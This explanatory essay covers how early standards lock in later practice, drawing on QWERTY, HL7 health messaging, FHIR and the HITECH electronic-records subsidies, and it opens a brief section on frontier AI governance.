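# How early health technology standards locked in later practice, and what this suggests about frontier AI governance

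## What does it mean for an early standard to lock in later practice?

Although newer formats have existed for years, many hospitals still send test results and admission notices between their computer systems in HL7 version 2. A group of hospitals and software vendors began drafting this text-based message format in 1987.

Some of the rules on who must protect a patient's privacy, how clinical trials are registered and how medical devices reach the market date from the first years of regulation in each area, and several have outlasted repeated attempts to change them. Economists, historians and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why early choices last. They agree that this happens often but disagree about whether it does much harm, since a choice can last because it was good or because it has become too hard to abandon.

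A *standard* is an agreed rule, format or definition that many organisations follow, by law or by custom. *Persistence* means that an early choice is still in use or in force, for whatever reason. *Lock-in* is persistence because change costs too much or needs too many parties to move together, even where a better option exists. *Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, so that early choices narrow later ones.

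Three further terms describe what holds a standard in place. *Switching cost* is the money, time and risk involved in moving from one standard to another. A hospital that changes its message format, for example, has to rewrite and test every connection to its laboratory, pharmacy and billing systems. A *network effect* is the gain each user gets when others use the same standard. Much of the value of a message format comes from this effect, so the hospital gains little from changing if the laboratory across town keeps the old format. The hospital also has an *installed base*, the systems, contracts and trained people built around the old standard.

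### How a worse option can win

Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the best-known demonstration that sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result. In his example, two new technologies compete. An adopter of A gains 10, plus 0.1 for every existing user of A, while an adopter of B gains 4, plus 0.3 for every existing user of B. Payoffs might rise with use because of network effects, or because makers improve a technology as they gain experience with it.

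| Existing users of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth 4. A's value rises with each new user, to 10.1 for the second adopter, 11 for the eleventh, and 20 once A has 100 users. B stays at 4 because it has no users. Everyone has a stronger reason to pick A than the person before, so B never gets its first user. Yet beyond 30 users, B would have been worth more than A with the same number of users, and at 100 users it would have been worth 34 against A's 20.

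How much the adopters lose depends on whether early adopters' payoffs rise as later users join, which Arthur's text left unclear. With a message format, everyone's payoff rises, so the early adopters of B would eventually have received the payoff of 34 too. With a machine that stays as it was when bought, the early adopters of B would have done badly permanently, and B's total payoff would have overtaken A's only at the 62nd adopter. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who corresponded with Arthur for their 1995 critique, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, say he had the machine in mind.

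Delay also makes it more expensive to help B win. Suppose a sponsor pays each adopter just enough to make B as attractive as A. If no one has adopted A yet, the sponsor must pay 20 adopters a total of 63 units of money, after which B is as attractive as A without a subsidy. Once A has 100 users, the sponsor must pay 54 adopters a total of about 435 units. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concluded that small subsidies to the excluded option achieve nothing, while large ones may shift the whole market and drive out the option that had been ahead.

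Strictly, the table shows lock-in without path dependence, because A wins regardless of who adopts first. The 1983 paper made order matter by assuming equal numbers of two kinds of adopter, one preferring A and the other B, who arrive in an unpredictable sequence. If each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff and the preference for B is worth 2, people who prefer B will choose it until A is more than 20 users ahead. After that, they choose A too, and so does everyone who follows. The lead rises and falls at random until one technology is far enough ahead to win over both groups. An observer who knew every preference and cost could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. If payoffs fell with use instead, any lead would tend to shrink, and early chance events would have no lasting effect.

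### The typewriter keyboard

Arthur's model shows that lock-in is possible. Paul David, a Stanford economic historian, persuaded many readers that it was real with the case he presented in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters swung up from beneath the paper, where the typist could not see them, and jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the clashes. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY. The layout was hardly entrenched at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines.

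Rivals soon found ways to avoid the jamming. In 1879 Lucien Crandall replaced typebars with a revolving sleeve that held the type. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines also had no typebars, and they came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. By the mid-1890s the engineering reason for QWERTY was disappearing, yet the industry settled on it at that time. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

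David's explanation centers on touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its keyboard, and a typist's skill was worth more if employers owned matching machines. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made the whole system cheaper to use. Manufacturers could also change the keys on a new design at little cost, while typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists.

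The argument so far is about timing, but David also called QWERTY the wrong system. He cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the gain in speed reportedly repaid the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days of full-time work.

### The objection, and what is left after it

That last claim has not held up well. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) traced most claims for the Dvorak keyboard to August Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, also supervised the Navy study, and they judged that its design plainly favoured his keyboard. Other studies found little or no advantage over QWERTY.

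Liebowitz and Margolis's wider objection is that writers on path dependence fail to distinguish three claims of very different strength. First-degree path dependence is an early choice that lasts and does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and never changes. In second-degree path dependence, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known so at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have found out about a better option that was worth the cost of reaching, and still failed to take it. Only the third-degree claim contradicts ordinary economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case of it in a market.

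They also argued that such cases should be rare, because Arthur's table leaves out owners and foresight. If a firm owned B, it could sell cheaply to the first users and recover the money from later ones. If the adopters could see that a hundred of them were coming, they would all pick B from the start. The history of home video recorders fits this argument better than it fits the table, because an early lead and a network effect were not enough for Betamax to hold the market. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975, two years before rival VHS machines reached American shops. VHS tapes ran longer, which buyers cared about, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

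Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants sticking with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory can hardly reproduce the decades of training and contracts that David thought caused lock-in. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and repeatable electronic searches to test the stories about QWERTY's history, and concluded that the results strongly supported David and Arthur. The dispute is therefore still open, though little support remains for the Navy's ten-day figure.

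Nobody disputes that the QWERTY layout outlasted the problem it was meant to solve, or that typists' training was a major reason. But a standard's persistence doesn't show that it is inferior or that switching would be worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the word "lock-in" for inferior outcomes that people could easily leave. In the broader sense given above, a hospital can be locked in to its old message format and still be right to keep it, if the gain from a new one would not cover the cost of switching.

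The objection is also weakest where the standard is a law. It relies largely on someone being able to profit by supplying the better option, and Liebowitz and Margolis conceded that legislatures and courts have no full counterpart to this entrepreneur. They were "less sanguine" that law escapes the problem when it evolves out of earlier law. But they also cited Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of how American states adopted statutes on limited liability companies, which found that the earliest version of a provision had no particular tendency to become the common one.

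### Why rules resist change more than products do

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) starts from the conditions under which the economist Brian Arthur expected a technology's payoffs to rise with use: high set-up costs, learning by practice, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. Public institutions meet all of them. A new agency is expensive to create, its staff and the firms it regulates learn its procedures, and lawyers, insurers and software companies arrange their own work around it.

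Pierson then argued that bad choices are harder to correct in politics than in markets. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere and an inventor can patent a better product, but a law binds even the people who dislike it, and nobody can patent a better one. Anyone who wants a different rule has to assemble a coalition, and most potential members would rather let others do the work, since they will benefit from the new rule either way. People who gain power under the existing rules can use it to write more rules in their own favour. Failure is also harder to see in politics, because a firm with a bad product loses money within months, whereas a poor regulation may take years to show its effects, and even then people will disagree about the cause. Pierson added that politicians have short time horizons and that most political institutions follow decision rules that favour the status quo.

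His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. One of his main examples is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for groups limited to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more later. That is a long time for a club to stay so large, but the other thirty had dropped below the threshold. Skocpol's count also covers membership organisations rather than laws, so statistical studies of how long laws last bear on his claim more directly.

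However, a government can move everybody to a new standard at once, which no single user can do. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one day in September 1967. Law is harder to change than a product when the obstacle is getting the powerful to agree, but easier when the only obstacle is that each user is waiting for the others.

Some rules are also hard to change because their makers wanted them to be. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it hard to alter so that none of them can back out later. Such a rule may look like lock-in from outside even though it works as its makers intended.

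Lock-in matters more because the people who make early choices usually cannot know what they are choosing, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, industry and daily life have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car, whose early British investigators worried a good deal about the dust it raised from untarred roads.

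In Arthur's table, the sponsor of B needs only 63 units at the start, but B has no users then, and nobody outside the model can read the 34 off the column. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs of error, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. This advice also has a drawback, since firms hesitate to build on a standard they expect to change.

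### Four questions to ask of an early standard

A standard's age proves very little by itself, and these arguments suggest what else to find out.

An early standard can lock in later practice only if there were real alternatives at the start. Without them, the order of events made no difference, and the standard's survival is not evidence of path dependence. The typewriter keyboard meets this condition because the Ideal layout was on sale as an alternative to QWERTY.

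One test of lock-in is whether a standard has outlasted its original reason. If it still does the job it was designed to do, its survival needs no special explanation. QWERTY, for example, stayed in use even though typebars that jammed were on their way out by the 1890s.

A serious attempt to replace a standard gives the best available measure of the switching cost. If nobody has tried, change may have been hopeless, or nobody may have minded the standard. For the QWERTY keyboard, the evidence is mostly Dvorak's long campaign for his alternative layout and a Navy trial that few would now rely on, which is why the debate has lasted so long.

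Any forecast of whether an early choice will last depends most on the mechanism that keeps it in place, because different mechanisms fail in different ways. A network effect loses much of its hold once someone builds a translator between the old and new formats. Trained habits fade as people retire. A legal definition can survive both of these changes, but a legislature with enough votes can end it quickly.

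### Frontier AI governance

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, international agreements and company commitments that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its first rules date from 2023 because lawmakers had until then mostly classified AI by its use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, for instance, set its strictest duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but a model that can write, program and answer medical questions has no single use. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4, released four months later, brought such models to the attention of the public and ministers. By the end of 2023, leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House, an American executive order had required the makers of the largest models to report on their safety tests, and 28 countries and the European Union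 had signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

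## Why do hospitals still exchange messages in a format designed in the 1980s?

In the 1970s American hospitals ran billing and patient registration on a mainframe, while their laboratories, pharmacies and radiology departments bought smaller computers from other makers. These machines could not exchange data. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center, staff sent paper forms to the laboratory, which retyped the patient's details and returned the results on paper.

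Donald Simborg, who took charge of computing at UCSF in 1976, wanted its computers to send messages directly to each other. His team and Steve Tolchin, a network specialist at Johns Hopkins University, built a network that went into daily use in 1981. It linked four minicomputers from different manufacturers, which handled registration, laboratory work, outpatient pharmacy and radiology. *The early history of health Level 7*, by the consultant René Spronk, is based on interviews with the people involved and describes the main fault of the first year. The registration system broadcast patients' details to the whole network about 400 times a day but could not check that every computer had received them. The team replaced the broadcasts with separate messages to each machine and required each machine to confirm receipt, which is how HL7 messages still work.

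Simborg then started a company, Simborg Systems, to sell a hospital network called StatLAN, whose message rules closely followed UCSF's. The company was struggling, with only four hospital customers. In 1985 its board decided to make the message rules public, because StatLAN seemed unlikely to sell unless it used a format that no single company owned.

The four hospitals and their software suppliers met in March 1987 to set up a standards organisation. About 45 of the 75 people officially counted were colleagues whom one organiser had brought so that the press would take the meeting seriously. Over the summer a working group of 7 to 15 people wrote version 1, mostly from StatLAN's rules, and presented it that October. They named it Health Level 7 after the top layer in a standard model of computer networks, where applications exchange data. The group called the next version 2.0 partly because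 the number sounded more mature. It followed in 1988 and was used mainly for demonstrations. Version 2.1, published in June 1990, added laboratory results.

### The rivals

HL7 had competitors in these years. Clement McDonald, a medical computing researcher at Indiana University, had argued since the early 1980s that medicine needed an equivalent of the grocery barcode. Journals rejected his editorial on the subject nine times, and some reviewers objected that physicians had no computers in their offices and never would. McDonald's committee began with laboratory results alone, and the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) published its 16-page standard in 1988.

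HL7 absorbed the rival ASTM standard. Wes Rishel, who had led the writing of version 1, met McDonald at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and in about a day they worked out a common format for laboratory results. McDonald then chaired both committees and tried to keep the two standards identical. By the mid-1990s, five or six people were attending the ASTM meetings and about 60 were attending the matching HL7 ones, and McDonald gave up on the ASTM standard.

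The other competitor was MEDIX, a committee of the engineers' institute IEEE, which had a more modern design. It never published a message standard, partly because its members could not agree on a data model. The president of SMS, a dominant vendor of hospital mainframe systems, told McDonald that the company would back MEDIX. McDonald answered that nothing of MEDIX existed yet, and SMS went with HL7.

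### One message, field by field

In the message below, simplified from a sample in MITRE's *History of FHIR*, a registration system notifies a laboratory that the hospital has admitted a patient.

```
MSH|^~\&|REG|NORTH|LAB|NORTH|202601150930||ADT^A01|0417|P|2.3
EVN|A01|202601150928
PID|||48213||DOE^JANE||19620910|F
PV1||I|W^389^1
OBX|1|NM|^Body Height||1.80|m|||||F
```

Each line is a *segment*, and its first three letters give its type. MSH is the message header. The punctuation after it sets the separators for the rest of the message, chiefly a vertical bar between fields and a caret between the parts of a field. The next fields give the sender (the registration system at a site called NORTH), the receiver (the laboratory at the same site) and the time. The security field after that is empty, so two bars appear together. ADT stands for admission, discharge and transfer, and A01 is the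 code for an admission. The laboratory's system will repeat the message number, 0417, when it confirms receipt. P marks a live message rather than one for training or testing, and 2.3 is the version of the standard.

EVN repeats the event code and adds the time staff recorded the admission. PID identifies the patient as number 48213, Jane Doe, born on 10 September 1962, female. PV1 describes the visit, with I for inpatient, then ward W, room 389, bed 1. OBX holds the first observation in the message, a number (NM) giving the patient's height as 1.80 metres. The F at the end means the result is final.

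The laboratory's system can recognise 19620910 as a date of birth only by its position, the seventh field of a PID segment, because nothing in the message labels it.

MEDIX's supporters wanted to send each value with its name attached, and the question came to a vote while the HL7 group was drafting version 2.0. About 12 of the 40 voters opposed the *delimited* format shown above. Part of the argument was about message size, because many hospital computers were connected by 9,600-baud serial lines. (Spronk writes that people thought the delimited messages were too big, but this is probably a slip, since labels can only add length.) Simborg also attributed the result to HL7's better marketing and its need for support from the mainframe vendors, who wrote their software in COBOL, which could not handle name and value pairs.

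Message size was a reasonable worry. The PID line above has 33 characters, and adding the labels patient_id, name, birth_date and sex would bring it to 56. A 9,600-baud line carried roughly 960 characters a second, so a 3,000-character message took about three seconds to send. If labels had lengthened the whole message in the same proportion, it would have taken more than five.

Neither technical reason holds today. Hospital networks are thousands of times faster, and common programming languages come with tools for reading labelled data. The drafters did not expect their format to last this long. In the introduction to version 2.1, HL7 explained that the international network standards were incomplete and that it wanted to offer something "useful in the interim". Internet protocols later displaced most of those standards, but hospitals kept using HL7's format.

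### How two correct systems misunderstand each other

The drafters of version 2 wanted any hospital to be able to adopt the standard without changing its own practices. They made only a few fields compulsory and let each hospital add its own segments, which by convention begin with the letter Z. They also wanted hospitals to upgrade one system at a time, so a receiver ignores any field it does not expect. For example, a registration system can start sending a new field in March, and the laboratory can start reading it in September.

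These rules made version 2 easy to adopt and extend, but they also allow two systems to follow the standard and still fail to communicate. Suppose a registration system uses a local segment to record that a patient needs isolation. A laboratory system from another vendor skips the segment and confirms that it has received the message. Both systems have followed the rules, but nobody in the laboratory learns that the patient needs isolation.

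Blank fields cause a similar problem. In version 2.1, an empty field means the receiver should keep its existing value, while two quotation marks with nothing between them mean it should erase that value. But a receiver that cannot handle missing fields may treat an empty one as an instruction to erase. If an update leaves the patient's phone number blank, one conforming system keeps the old number and another deletes it.

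Codes are a third source of trouble. In the OBX line above, the sender has left the space before the caret empty, where a code for the test belongs. A person can read "Body Height", but a program that files results by code cannot file this one. Many laboratories do send codes, but ones they made up themselves. *Standards Adoption Among Health Information Exchange Organizations* (Chang, Larson and Strawley, 2024) covers the American networks that pass records between hospitals, clinics and insurers. Of the 65 networks that answered a question about this, 46 percent were translating laboratories' codes into LOINC, the common list.

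Grahame Grieve, a developer who worked on HL7's later standards, argued in a comment on the blog HL7 Watch (2011) that version 2 did well because it gave people "loose semantics", and that it does not scale for the same reason. Tiwari, Jha and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a review of 107 studies, that hospitals widely adopted version 2, but that local customisation often left the meaning of the data incomplete across institutions.

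### What a shared format saved

Without a common format, every pair of systems that exchanges data needs its own link. If ten systems all exchange data with each other, they need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh system adds ten more. With a common format, each system needs one adapter, so ten systems need ten adapters and an eleventh adds one more.

In the early 1990s, HL7's promoters also told hospitals that an interface cost around $100,000 without HL7 and about $10,000 with it. On those figures, connecting ten systems to one another would have cost $4.5 million without HL7 and $100,000 with it. Few hospitals needed every pair connected, so the real saving was smaller. The large vendors of whole-hospital systems said that HL7's supporters were wildly exaggerating how easy the interfaces were. Both sides had a commercial interest, since small vendors needed cheap interfaces to sell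 to hospitals at all, and the large vendors were losing income from building expensive ones.

Local variation also reduces the work that a shared format saves. Whenever people connecting two systems have to agree on which optional fields and codes to use, they do part of the work of building a separate link.

The saving was still large enough that hospitals began requiring HL7 from their suppliers. Between 1989 and 1991 several large vendors joined the organisation, partly to keep an eye on it. Each vendor that adopted the format made it more useful to the others using it. The American National Standards Institute accredited HL7 in 1994.

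### Why version 3 did not replace it

HL7's members knew about the ambiguity and spent more than a decade trying to fix it. In 1996 they decided to build the Reference Information Model, a single formal model of everything a health message might need to describe. By 1999 it had 130 classes of things and 987 attributes, according to Spronk's *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3*. The modellers then merged most of the classes, leaving fewer than two dozen. An ordered test, a scheduled test and a performed test all became Acts, distinguished by an attribute called "mood". To design a message, a committee narrowed this general model in stages until it described one kind of exchange.

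The first version 3 standards came out in 2005 and used XML, a labelled text format. They reduced ambiguity, but a programmer who wanted to send a laboratory result first had to understand several layers of abstract modelling. For a hospital with dozens of working version 2 connections, switching was also expensive.

In Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011), Grieve wrote that version 3's models were too big to use without a large programme and highly skilled insiders. Grieve also argued that version 3 imposed consistency on the standard, although HL7 had not caused most of the inconsistency. A formal model can define "admission" in a message without changing when each hospital considers a patient admitted.

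Adoption fits Grieve's first point. By 2011 national programmes in England, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia and parts of Canada were running version 3 messages, because governments could supply the money and the specialists. Uptake in the United States was very low apart from drug labels and clinical documents. In a companion post, *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (Health Intersections, 2011), Grieve credited version 3 with making HL7 matter to governments, noting that the heads of five or six national programmes had joined the task force on its future. But by 2023 only a few projects still used version 3 messages.

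The exception was the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), a version 3 format for documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters. A CDA document contains text that a person can read and may also contain coded data that a computer can process. If the receiving system cannot use the codes, it can still show the text to a doctor, so two hospitals can start exchanging documents before they have agreed on every code. CDA also provided a standard way to send a whole document, which version 2 lacked. American rules on electronic records later called for a version of CDA. Grieve thought that CDA had succeeded almost in spite of what it took from version 3, and had heard from many people who would have preferred version 2 segments inside something like a web page.

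### FHIR

In August 2011 Grieve offered HL7 a draft of what it might design if it started again. He modelled it on the web interface of Highrise, a commercial program that several people had recommended as simple to work with (Grieve 2011, *Letter to RFH Readers*). The draft became Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"). FHIR divides health data into *resources*, such as Patient or Observation, and gives each record a web address from which a program can fetch it, much as a browser fetches a page. The draft kept the version 3 model, but programmers no longer had to see it. A resource normally includes a data element only if about 80 percent of the relevant systems will use it, and extensions cover the rest.

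Jane Doe's details look like this in FHIR:

```
{"resourceType": "Patient",
 "name": [{"family": "Doe", "given": ["Jane"]}],
 "gender": "female",
 "birthDate": "1962-09-10"}
```

Each value now has its name attached, as the losing side had wanted in the vote on version 2.0.

HL7 published the first draft standard, with 49 resources, in September 2013. Two years later, it began grading each resource by how much it had been tested.

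| Level | What a resource needs to reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 | HL7 has accepted it as a draft |
| 1 | No known technical errors |
| 2 | Successful tests between several systems at a public testing event |
| 3 | Quality checks and a community ballot |
| 4 | Tests across its full intended use, formal publication and at least one prototype |
| 5 | Use in at least five live systems in at least two countries |
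| Normative | Later changes must not break existing software |

HL7 therefore tries to delay lock-in until a design has proved itself in use, which partly addresses the Collingridge dilemma. But users sometimes commit to a design earlier. Release 4, published in 2019, was the first with normative content, which covered 11 of its 145 resources. In 2020 the American government made Release 4 the required version for certified record systems. Release 5 followed in March 2023, but two years later Release 4 was still the most common main version in HL7's survey of national experts.

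FHIR also avoided version 3's hardest problem, because hospitals could add it without removing anything. Grieve's letter had stressed that the draft was "not a drop in replacement" for HL7's existing standards. A hospital can keep sending admission messages to its laboratory in version 2 while a patient's phone app reads the results through FHIR. App developers had no investment in version 2 software, and they could use the same web tools as for any other app.

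### Which formats are in use

Chang and colleagues' figures come from a survey of American health information exchanges between January and July 2023. Of the 90 eligible organisations, 77 replied. The table shows the share that routinely used each format.

| Format | Sent or made available (68 answers) | Received (63 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2, any message type | 71% | 78% |
| CDA documents | 68% | 63% |
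| FHIR | 15% | 11% |

Ninety percent of survey respondents routinely received version 2 admission, discharge and transfer messages, probably in part because a federal rule requires many hospitals to send such notices. The survey is more than three years old, and it covers traffic between organisations, so it is only indirect evidence of what hospitals use internally.

FHIR is much more widely used for patients' apps. According to federal figures reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, 70 percent of American hospitals offered patients access through FHIR-enabled apps in 2024. Both sets of numbers can be right because they count different uses.

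HL7 also surveys national experts each year with Firely, a company that sells FHIR software. HL7's *Global Insights on FHIR Adoption, Regulation, and Implementation* (2025) drew on 82 respondents from 52 countries, surveyed that April. In a summary for Firely, wardweistra (2025) reported that 71 percent said FHIR had at least a few uses in their country, up from 66 percent in 2024. The 2026 survey had 101 respondents from 63 countries. Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability* reported that 62 percent of them described active use and 20 percent called FHIR their country's primary standard.

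The lower figure for 2026 probably does not mean that countries abandoned FHIR. The later survey reached 11 more countries, and its reported wording differs slightly. The respondents were also chosen for their expertise and sometimes contradicted others from the same country. Firely itself advised treating the 2025 results as qualitative. The 20 percent figure is more informative because the respondents follow FHIR closely, yet only that share said it had become the main standard where they live.

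### The case for leaving it alone

Keeler (2022) raised the idea of abolishing HL7v2 in *Abolishing HL7v2*, a post on FHIR's discussion forum, and several developers defended the old format. Cooper Thompson argued that it makes sense to keep existing connections that work and cost less to maintain than to replace, and that FHIR is better suited to new projects than to "rip and replace". John Moehrke compared version 2 with TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol, which has remained in use despite several supposedly better successors because their benefits did not outweigh the pain of changing.

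This argument is strongest inside a single hospital. The ambiguity of version 2 causes the most work when two systems are first connected, because analysts have to agree what each optional field and local code means. If a registration system and a laboratory have exchanged messages for fifteen years, analysts settled those questions long ago. Moving the two systems to FHIR would mean paying for much of that work again to send the same admission notices.

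Between organisations, the work has to be repeated because each new partner brings its own codes and habits. An app developer who wants to reach thousands of hospitals cannot negotiate with each of them, and FHIR has spread fastest for this kind of connection. Even there, FHIR is not always simple. Kevin Mayfield, another developer in the discussion, complained that many FHIR versions of old version 2 messages looked more like version 3.

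## What happened when the United States paid for electronic records before they could share data?

Patients' apps can only fetch records that hospitals keep electronically, and in 2008 few American hospitals had electronic records. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the stimulus law of February 2009, paid hospitals and doctors to use them. Within a decade nearly every hospital had a system, but many of these systems exchanged data poorly, and by then Congress had passed a second law to address that.

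### What the money paid for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid a doctor up to $44,000 over five years. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, paid up to $63,750 over six. To set a hospital's Medicare payment, the government took $2 million, added $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients. It paid the full amount in the first year, then three quarters, half and a quarter of it in the next three. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a 40 percent Medicare share would have received about $1.5 million in the first year and $3.8 million over all four. Hospitals that started after 2013 got less, and from 2015 Medicare cut its ordinary payments to those that had not complied.

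To receive the money, providers had to show "meaningful use" of the software they bought, which the Act defined to include exchanging health information electronically and reporting on the quality of care. Regulators phased in these requirements. In Stage 1, which began in 2011, a hospital had to meet 14 compulsory objectives and five more from a menu of ten. Most concerned work inside the hospital, such as entering drug orders by computer. The compulsory objective on exchange required a single test of sending clinical data to another provider, and a hospital met it even if the test failed.

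Stage 2 began for hospitals in October 2013. A hospital then had to provide a summary of care for more than half of the patients it passed on to other providers, but it had to send only 10 percent electronically and could use paper or fax for the rest.

The software also had to be certified. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, published criteria, and approved laboratories tested each product against them with scripted exercises. The programme was voluntary for vendors, but a hospital could not claim its payment without a certified product. Under the first criteria, published in 2010, products could use either of two formats for patient summaries, and federal rules specified HL7 version 2 for some reports to public health agencies.

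A laboratory test could also fail to show how software worked in use. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle the government's claim that it had cheated on its test. The software was supposed to handle a full set of standard drug codes, but prosecutors alleged that the company had typed in only the sixteen used in the test.

### How much adoption the subsidy caused

The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9 percent in 2008 to 16 percent in 2010, 44 percent in 2012 and 76 percent in 2014, according to *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026). It reached 98 percent in 2018 and has been 99 percent since 2020. Among office doctors, the share rose from 17 percent in 2008 to 91 percent in 2024.

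The series somewhat overstates the rise because its first and last figures measure slightly different things. It is labeled "certified" records, but federal certification did not exist in 2008. The 9 percent comes from a survey that counted only hospitals whose systems had a specific set of functions, which is a stricter test than owning a certified product.

Only short-term acute care hospitals could claim the hospital payments. To test whether the payments caused the rise in adoption of electronic records, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared these hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, before the programme began (2008–10) and afterwards (2011–15). The data covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

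| Average yearly gain in adoption | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as it did at ineligible ones, the programme added about 8 percentage points a year. Without it, adoption at eligible hospitals would have risen by 6.4 points a year, from 16 percent in 2010 to about 42 percent in 2014. It actually reached 76 percent.

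The comparison depends on the two groups being otherwise alike in relevant ways, and they were not. Eligible hospitals were already adopting faster before the money arrived, and psychiatric hospitals have less use for software built around surgery and laboratory orders. Adoption also tends to speed up on its own once a technology is familiar, and this may have been about to happen in the larger hospitals first. The 11-point gap between the groups after 2011 is still too large for these differences to explain easily. The study compared a subsidy with no subsidy, so it does not show whether a subsidy with stricter conditions on data exchange would have worked as well.

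### The argument that the order was wrong

Critics of HITECH argue that the government should have made sure electronic records could share data before paying hospitals to adopt them. Because the full payment went only to hospitals that started by 2013, hospitals that wanted it had to buy what was already on sale. Those products had mostly been developed inside single institutions, and their makers had little reason to make it easy to move data to other systems. By the time Stage 2 of the program required modest electronic exchange, about half of all hospitals had a system in place.

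In 2009 Kenneth Mandl and Isaac Kohane, two physicians working on medical computing in Boston, urged the government to pay for a platform on which hospitals could swap one application for another, as people do on a phone. In December 2010 a council of presidential science advisers called for a common language for exchanging medical data, in which each item would carry its own label. ONC funded work on Mandl and Kohane's idea, but the large payments went to complete record systems.

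Once a hospital had bought such a system, replacing it was expensive because the hospital had to move years of patient data, rebuild its connections to laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain every nurse and doctor. Partners HealthCare, a large Boston hospital group, spent about $1.2 billion switching to Epic's software.

The market for hospital electronic records is now concentrated. KLAS Research, which surveys hospitals about their software, put Epic's share of American acute care hospitals at about 42 percent at the end of 2024, Oracle Health's (formerly Cerner) at about 23 percent and Meditech's at about 15 percent. All three companies date from 1979 or earlier. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of each firm's share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three firms alone bring the total to about 2,500, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines any market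 above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

It is less clear how much of this HITECH caused. Certification probably favoured large vendors, because testing a product costs much the same whether ten hospitals use it or a thousand. But Epic gained a net 176 hospitals in 2024, years after Medicare's bonus payments ended, and many of them had left a rival. So high switching costs did not keep these hospitals with their first vendors. Hospitals can exchange records more easily with neighbours that use the same vendor, and this network effect may now matter more than their original choice of vendor.

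### The ban on information blocking

In 2015 ONC reported to Congress that some vendors charged fees high enough to discourage connections, and that some hospital groups withheld records to keep patients from going elsewhere. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 banned this conduct, which it called *information blocking*. The term covers any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires it or an exception applies. A software developer or exchange network can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act left the health department to set "disincentives" for hospitals and doctors, which it did not finalize until 2024.

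The Act also told ONC to make vendors open their systems to outside software "without special effort". ONC carried out both parts in one rule, published in May 2020, which added the information-blocking provisions and modified the existing certification criteria (HFMA, 2022). The main change required certified systems to give apps access through FHIR Release 4, and vendors had to supply this to their customers by the end of 2022. That was thirteen years after HITECH and at least four years after adoption had become nearly complete.

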